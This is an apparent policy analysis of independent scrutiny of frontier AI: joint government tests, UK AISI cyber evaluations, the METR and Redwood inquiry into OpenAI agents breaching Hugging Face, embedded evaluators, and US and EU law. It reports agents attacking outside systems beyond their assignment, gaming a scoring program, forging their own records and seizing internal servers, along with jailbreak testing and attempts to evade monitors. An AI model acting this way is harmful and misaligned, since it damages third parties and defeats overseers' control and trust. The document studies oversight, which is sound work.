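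The proposals offer companies little in return. Ho and colleagues suggest that member states could share or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions, as CERN's members do. For the governance organisation, they suggest giving participating countries access to AI technology or computing power, and letting countries refuse imports of AI from places that fail to meet the standards. All of these incentives are for states. A developer with its own data centres has little need for a public computer and may think that sharing inventions would help its competitors.

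Meta's example suggests that public suspicion can motivate a company to work with outside researchers. Meta had faced years of accusations that it had damaged democracy, and it could not clear itself with research that only its own staff had seen. An AI developer under similar suspicion might also want outsiders to vouch for it. But companies will be keenest to take part when they expect favorable findings, so a project that relied on their enthusiasm would end up studying the questions most likely to make them look good.

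The best protection against this is to settle the terms before anyone knows the results, as Meta and the academics did when they ruled out a veto over publication. A joint project could also require companies to accept some questions they did not choose and to log changes to their systems during each study. Few developers would volunteer for all of that, but public contracts or safe harbours might persuade some. Import restrictions, which Ho and colleagues proposed for countries, might work even better if they depended on what each company had agreed to show, because no large developer could ignore the loss of a major market.

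## Government AI institutes testing models together

Several governments have set up institutes that can test AI models themselves, so they don't have to rely on published papers or a company's answers to a questionnaire. Nine countries and the EU have linked their institutes in an international network, which has run three joint tests. In principle, the network could let many countries examine a private model together. Companies have given early access to individual institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but that access doesn't seem to extend beyond them.

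### From safety to measurement

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

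That doesn't explain why the word "safety" was dropped. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The US had sat out the third joint test, and its own institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Lately the network has produced more guidance than tests. Members agree that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable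 and get a model to perform at its best. This work is useful, but none of it needs a company's permission. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined all three joint exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and found no published exercise after July 2025.

### The three exercises

Most of the models in these exercises were open, meaning anyone can download their weights. A closed model runs only on systems its developer controls.

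| Exercise | Models tested | Subject | Institutes known to have run the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | General knowledge, invented facts, several languages | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (both open) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan for one language each |
| July 2025, first strand | One open, one closed, both unnamed | Data leaks and fraud by agents, in nine languages | Singapore, France, South Korea |
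| July 2025, second strand | Two open, both unnamed | Agents' cybersecurity skills | UK, Australia, EU |

The first exercise was a pilot, mainly to compare testing methods. According to Singapore AISI, the institutes ran Meta's Llama model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They learned that small changes in method can change a result a lot. Governments need to know this before they accuse a company of misreporting a score, since two honest testers can get different scores from the same model.

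*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise in detail. It lists every member except the United States as a participant, although Adan and colleagues also count the US. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Another AI model judged the answers, and people from the institutes checked its judgements.

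The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which, so the public learned less than it could have, even though anyone can download the models. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

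The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A common mistake was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help. These figures are rough because the institutes used only one run per language and few reviewers.

Joint testing drew on local knowledge that a single institute would have struggled to match. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

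The third exercise tested agents, and all members except the US took part. The first strand used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools, and Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Some scores in the previous exercise reached about 99%, but the models, subjects and amount of data differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time.

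In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes were more interested in how test settings affected scores. Doubling the text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

### Who ran the models

None of the three exercises gave every member access to an unreleased private model, and none is known to have given every member access to any private model. The third exercise was the only one known to test a closed model, and only three institutes are known to have run models in that strand. UK AISI doesn't say whether the closed model was already on sale. If it was, the institutes may have needed only an ordinary customer account.

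Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored the results with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that caused them.

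This division of work may be fair. It saves time, and Canada is rich, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain its role. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether either country wanted to do more. But an institute that only translates and reviews can't rerun a test it distrusts. It could fix this for an open model by downloading it and finding enough computing power, but for a closed model it would also need the developer's permission.

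### What the UK institute received

In 2026, Anthropic limited the initial release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, to a small group of partners. UK AISI tested the model and published its findings about a week after Anthropic's announcement. The institute found that Mythos Preview was similar to other recent frontier models on individual security tasks, but seemed better at linking them into a long attack. These findings gave the public some independent evidence about a model that most people couldn't use.

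UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment during a cybersecurity test, as other models had done (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute used AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so Astra could not harm anything real.

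Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did this occasionally after the testers made the limits in its instructions clearer. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

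By contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be right, because the tests were different. But someone who read only OpenAI's launch announcement would have thought that Astra was much better at staying within its limits, when an outside test had found the opposite. OpenAI's system card did describe independent tests that found such attacks. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

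UK AISI acknowledged that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently, and it claimed only that the model might attempt such attacks in the real world.

In December UK AISI published another test of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to break into a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. UK AISI admitted that a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than it intended. That makes the result less impressive, though GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the test was still hard.

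OpenAI evidently kept working with UK AISI after the unflattering report in September. This is some evidence that the institute doesn't have to please companies to keep its access, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

The published tests show that UK AISI could test Astra before release, with some safeguards off, and publish critical findings. The other terms of its access seem to be in agreements that neither the institute nor OpenAI has made public. It would be useful to know how long the institute had with each model, whether OpenAI could comment on a draft, and what it could ask the institute to leave out. Time is a particular worry because, as an evaluator told Axios in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent testers used to get about five weeks with a model before release but now sometimes get as little as five days.

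The access is also voluntary, so OpenAI could refuse it for the next model. It seems to cover only the model, and not the company's records, which a few outside investigators have been allowed to examine.

### Why access stops at one government

Contracts are the simplest obstacle to joint testing. A company that shares a version of its model with safeguards disabled will want to control who uses it, and an institute that passed the model on without permission would probably not receive another. A company could name several institutes in one agreement, but it has little reason to. A favourable result from UK AISI makes the company's claims more credible, while a second test by Canada's institute would add less credibility and risk an unfavourable result.

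Security is a better reason for caution. UK AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a disclosure about models trying to compromise outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If this can happen at such an experienced institute, a company may reasonably worry about nine more running its model. But the company could let staff from the other institutes work at one secure site, which would be safer than having every institute run the model separately. They would need enough time, since the network newly translated more than 6,000 prompts for its second exercise, which would be difficult to do in five days.

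National interest is harder to deal with. A government that tests a model with advanced cyber skills may learn about weaknesses in software that it and its rivals both use. It will want to protect its own systems first, and its intelligence agencies may want to keep some of the weaknesses secret. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US already share a great deal of intelligence, so they might be willing to share these findings too. Getting all ten members to share them would be much harder.

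Companies would also have to trust every institute's staff and the government behind it. OpenAI, for example, might fear that what it showed France's institute would reach its French competitor Mistral AI, even if the staff were discreet. The EU can rely less on trust, because its law gives the European Commission power to evaluate models.

### Sharing tests and results

Kenya's part in the third exercise suggests a way around some of these obstacles. UK AISI could run other members' tests on an unreleased model and send back the scores. Kenya could then find out whether the model would help with fraud in Kiswahili before anyone in Kenya could use it, and the model would never leave the UK's control. Kenya would have to trust the UK's scores at first, but it could repeat some of the tests after release. The public version would have its safeguards on, so the scores wouldn't match exactly,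 but a large, unexplained difference would be worth investigating.

The members haven't settled how much evaluators should share. Canada's institute argues for openness about the purpose and methods of a test, but would withhold dangerous material such as data on chemical weapons or effective jailbreaks, an approach UK AISI calls "selective disclosure". Withholding test material would also help stop models from learning the tests in advance. Scale AI, the American institute's partner, has kept back the data for a new test of 600 chemistry questions for this reason. Each extra institute that holds a copy of a test makes a leak more likely, so members may also be reluctant to share their best tests with each other.

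Adan and colleagues go further, proposing that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish. They also call for long-term funding and dedicated computing power for African institutes. The network could and should adopt most of this right away for open models. For unreleased models, the proposal requires a kind of access that no company is known to have given the network.

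### Giving companies a place at the summits

Before the Paris summit in February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the international AI summits be split into two tracks, to bring governments and developers together more regularly. The first track would deal with the governance of advanced AI and be limited to a core group of countries, chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their legal authority over leading developers. The leading AI companies would also join this track, perhaps as observers. The second track would cover AI's public benefits and include many more countries.

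They also recommended meetings between the annual summits, a small permanent staff, and regular contact with the institutes' network. This would give governments more chances to follow up on companies' promises. The summits have secured some promises before, such as companies' agreement at Seoul in 2024 to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Governments could likewise ask each company to provide one unreleased model for joint testing by the next summit.

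But an observer seat at a summit doesn't oblige a company to show anyone anything. Including companies might also give them more influence over the rules they have to follow. Two of the paper's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably qualify for a seat.

Other proposals would give the institutes real power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the network could grow into an international agency that monitors safeguards and eventually inspects data centres. Countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of the models and of companies' security and management, and could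 pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Companies would then have to cooperate. But the network has been moving towards technical guidance instead, and neither plan would achieve much without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more modest request. They called for an international body that would set standards for containing models with advanced cyber skills and keep a register of serious security incidents, which it would eventually publish (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). If companies had to report incidents, the register could reveal problems that no test of a finished model would find.

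## Investigators and auditors let in by companies

A government institute that tests a model before release can learn a lot about how it behaves, but usually sees little of what has happened inside the company. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the company let three outside researchers examine what had happened internally. This was a private arrangement between American organisations, not a multilateral one, but the researchers saw more of private AI research than any international panel has. Their experience gives a good idea of what a panel would have to ask for.

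### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack. On 29 July it added that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the agents had behaved. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems.

The two groups' joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the other, whether the test itself had contributed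 to the misconduct.

OpenAI had planned one visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice because they kept finding gaps in what they had received.

| Visit | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, later about 285; the agents' message board, late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | An estimate that most of the relevant activity was missing |
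| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Over 90% of activity on the message board covered; proof that agents had forged parts of their own records |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators sampled messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much fuller set. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the investigators might never have learned about the forged records.

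They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

### What the investigators added

About 700 agents took part in the attack, rather than the one or two previously assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, so people knew the agents had worked together before they knew how many took part.

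METR and Redwood found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they thought it would notice that they had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, the program did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them.

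In its own technical report, published the same day, 26 August, OpenAI explained that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. That is compatible with the investigators' account, but an agent that looks for solutions is less worrying than one that studies its examiner to deceive it. The investigators also searched for agents that had thought of alerting a person, and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

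Three people could not get through all this material in six days without AI help, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research acknowledges in its web edition of the joint report that these agents made errors and that the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied to them. Any panel investigating a similar incident would have the same problem. It could at least repeat the most important searches with an open model from another developer, run on the company's own machines so that no data left the company.

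### Questions outside the agreement

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the message boards its agents had been using since May, and their takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

The cut-off also weakened the evidence about the days the investigators did examine. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have made much difference, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from the final days.

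They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. On most of these points the public has only OpenAI's word, though its report is fairly candid. Around 26 May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal server, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. It restarted cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

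Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly put these missed warnings in its headline. They bear directly on whether OpenAI was negligent, which is what critics of the UN panel's brief on the attack wanted to discuss. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to check the warnings. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers.

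Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The joint report gives only a summary, in which agents were to exploit one specified weakness and would fail if they used another route.

According to The Decoder, METR said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it had never suggested that six days would be enough. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause.

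### Redactions and self-restraint

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators could not overrule a cut, but they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not. OpenAI returned comments or cuts four times before publication.

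Some of the cuts were important. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details would have helped readers judge whether training had taught the agents to cheat.

Even so, these terms were better than those of an ordinary evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR published it on 26 June, the day agents in one of OpenAI's tests first gained administrator access to the internal server. The access METR listed covered the model and some written answers from the company, but no logs that would have shown what was happening on the server.

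The investigators also held back somewhat by choice. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR is franker still in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from an earlier exercise with several companies. It had let companies drop out silently, contested few of their redactions, and in some cases chosen not to make an unflattering claim. Few organisations admit this, and readers should trust METR more for it, but they still can't tell what the missing claims were.

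### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a longer period, so it can look for problems before they become public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. This was an odd choice, since Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because an accountant who audits a client while selling products with it has a reason not to upset the client.

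Anthropic's later agreement with METR is much stronger. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to block publication and can request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agreed.

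METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

METR can now choose what to investigate, which it could not do during the Hugging Face inquiry. It has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's list of its work, and is separately investigating incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. It's too early to say whether the new access will produce findings that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

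### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). This is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
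- Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not tell the public what it learns about models that are only for internal use.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The groups get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But thezvi points out that the evaluators' access is well short of an employee's, because they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

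The rule on interviews is particularly restrictive. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since employees can be wrong. But the rule also gives the company a good deal of control over information that was never written down.

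Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. That fear would make interviews less useful even if the dismissals were justified.

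OpenAI has arranged at least one other examination since the summer. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise tested OpenAI's repairs better than anything in the August reports, though it covered only the monitoring.

### The White House accord

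On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The accord extends the idea of outside scrutiny to companies that had shown less interest in it. But it is voluntary and leaves open who should pay the evaluators, what they may see and whom they report to. A company could probably satisfy it with terms like METR's at Anthropic or with a short review by a friendly consultancy. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill the accord, and they may well do so, but thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

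### From invitation to legal duty

Several American states have started to replace this discretion with legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that makes a false statement or fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than when it answers the OECD's questionnaire.

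The law also covers some private research. Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

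It's unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident. Under the law, a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents forged their records to fool a scoring program, but lawyers could argue at length about whether that meets the test.

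SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company about serious dangers. It does not mention outside evaluators, so it may offer little protection to an employee who tells METR more than the company allows.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to the Californian law. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual reports. Under both laws, officials mostly receive what the company writes, and neither law requires the company to let in an outside investigator.

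Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits, so a company can no longer choose whether anyone examines it. The effect depends on who picks the auditor, what records the auditor can demand, and whether anyone outside the company can read more than a summary. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, an audit law could produce more arrangements like Accenture's with Anthropic.

The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation into the large AI companies. Unlike invited evaluators, it can demand internal documents. But it generally keeps them confidential, and its job is to enforce American law rather than to inform other countries.

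### What a panel would have to match

Invited access has been fast as well as deep. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing on terms with OpenAI, while the first papers from the Facebook election studies took almost three years. The UN panel's September brief on the attack drew on METR and Redwood's work.

But OpenAI called in the investigators after Hugging Face had discovered and disclosed the attack. A company has much less reason to invite anyone to study an incident that nobody else knows about. Wagner's phrase for the Facebook studies, "independence by permission", applies here too, and OpenAI gave permission only for certain dates and questions. Embedded evaluators working under the terms METR has at Anthropic could deal with much of this problem, as long as Anthropic keeps renewing the invitation.

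The field also relies heavily on METR, which investigated OpenAI's incident, is investigating Anthropic's, and is an embedded evaluator at both companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need the companies' money, but it could not do most of this work without their cooperation. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. More evaluators would make the field less dependent on METR's judgement and goodwill, but each one would need to keep the companies' secrets safe.

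Other countries have no part in these arrangements, even when they are affected. OpenAI's agents also got into websites belonging to the Australian government and the United Nations, but the joint inquiry could not consider targets unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Neither Australia nor the UN had a say in the inquiry's questions.

In the next inquiry of this kind, a multilateral panel could ask to nominate one of the investigators and to add a few questions at the start, as OpenAI did. It could also ask that a few of its members read the private report, with all 100 or more extracts, under the same duty of confidentiality as the investigators. A company that had already let in METR would give up little more by agreeing, if it and its government trusted the people the panel chose.

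## The EU's scientific panel: expert advice backed by legal powers

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records with the company's permission, but the EU's scientific panel can seek a company's documents without its consent. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created this panel of experts to help the European Commission's AI Office supervise general-purpose AI models, including the frontier models on sale in Europe. To get a company's documents, the panel must ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to demand them. A company that refuses the Commission's demand risks a large fine.

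No other multilateral panel on AI has this kind of legal backing. But the Commission can refuse the panel's requests, and the law may not cover models that a company only tests or uses internally.

### Sixty independent experts

Article 68 of the Act required the Commission to set up the panel. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), no country may have more than three members, and at least 80% must come from the EU or from European Free Trade Association countries, such as Norway and Switzerland.

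The European Commission's list also includes ten people from elsewhere, among them two Americans and one Chinese national. Members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member.

The independence rules are stricter than the UN's. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that during their term, experts may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider, so a Google DeepMind employee could not serve. The Commission also publishes members' declarations of interest, as the Umeå researchers wanted the UN panel to do.

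It's unclear whether the rule covers a contract held by an expert's organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The AI Office has to manage such conflicts, and Hobbhahn would do well to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. But a panel without anyone from the evaluation groups would know much less about how to test a frontier model.

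The panel mostly gives advice. Its members help the AI Office decide which models need the closest supervision and how to evaluate them, and national authorities can ask for their help too. The panel can also warn the AI Office about a particular model, which may lead to an investigation.

### From a suspicion to a company's files

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

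| Step | What it takes from the panel | Who decides | What the provider must supply | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A simple majority, or 31 of 60 members | The Commission decides whether to act on it | Nothing yet | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A third of the members, or 20 of 60 | The AI Office may grant or refuse the panel's request | The documents and information that the Commission specifies | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
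| Evaluation (Article 92) | No vote, but the Commission may appoint members to do the testing | The AI Office, after consulting a board of EU governments | Access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks | The same |

To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU as a whole, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Under Article 90, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission "may" then use its powers. The Act's preamble uses slightly stronger language, describing alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but it does not bind the Commission. In practice, the Commission would find it hard to ignore 31 of its own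 experts, at least if the public knew about the alert.

The panel can base its suspicions on published research, its members' own tests of public models, or what people tell them. The AI Office also has a tool through which employees can report breaches in confidence, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These reports could reveal records that outsiders don't know exist, but they go to the AI Office, which would have to share them with the panel.

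When the panel wants documents from a company, one member takes charge of the request as rapporteur and must show that the information is necessary and proportionate to the panel's work. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission writes to the company. The letter must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information requested, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also send such a letter without a request from the panel.

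The company risks the same fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer as for not answering. This is the most important difference from voluntary questionnaires, which carry no penalty for a vague answer. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

The AI Office may go further and evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can ask for access through the connection that ordinary customers use, or for deeper access. If the results cause serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

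METR and Redwood learned a good deal from interviews with staff, which neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions. The Commission can send a company written questions, but lawyers will probably write the answers.

### What the panel may publish

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect what they learn in confidence, including trade secrets, source code and information whose disclosure could harm an investigation or national security. Panel members have signed declarations of confidentiality. The Act restricts what recipients can do with trade secrets but gives companies no general right to withhold them from the Commission.

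The panel is supposed to publish its opinions and recommendations, so it could explain why it thinks a type of safeguard is inadequate. It could also publish the reasons for an alert if they came from public sources. But it could not publish a company's logs or methods, and during an open investigation it might have to withhold even a simple figure, such as how often a model acted against its instructions. The panel should at least have the right, as METR does at Anthropic, to tell readers what kind of material it had to leave out.

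Other governments might learn more than the public. Under Article 78, the Commission and EU countries may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Australia, which had no part in METR and Redwood's inquiry, could in principle receive evidence this way.

### The Commission's first requests

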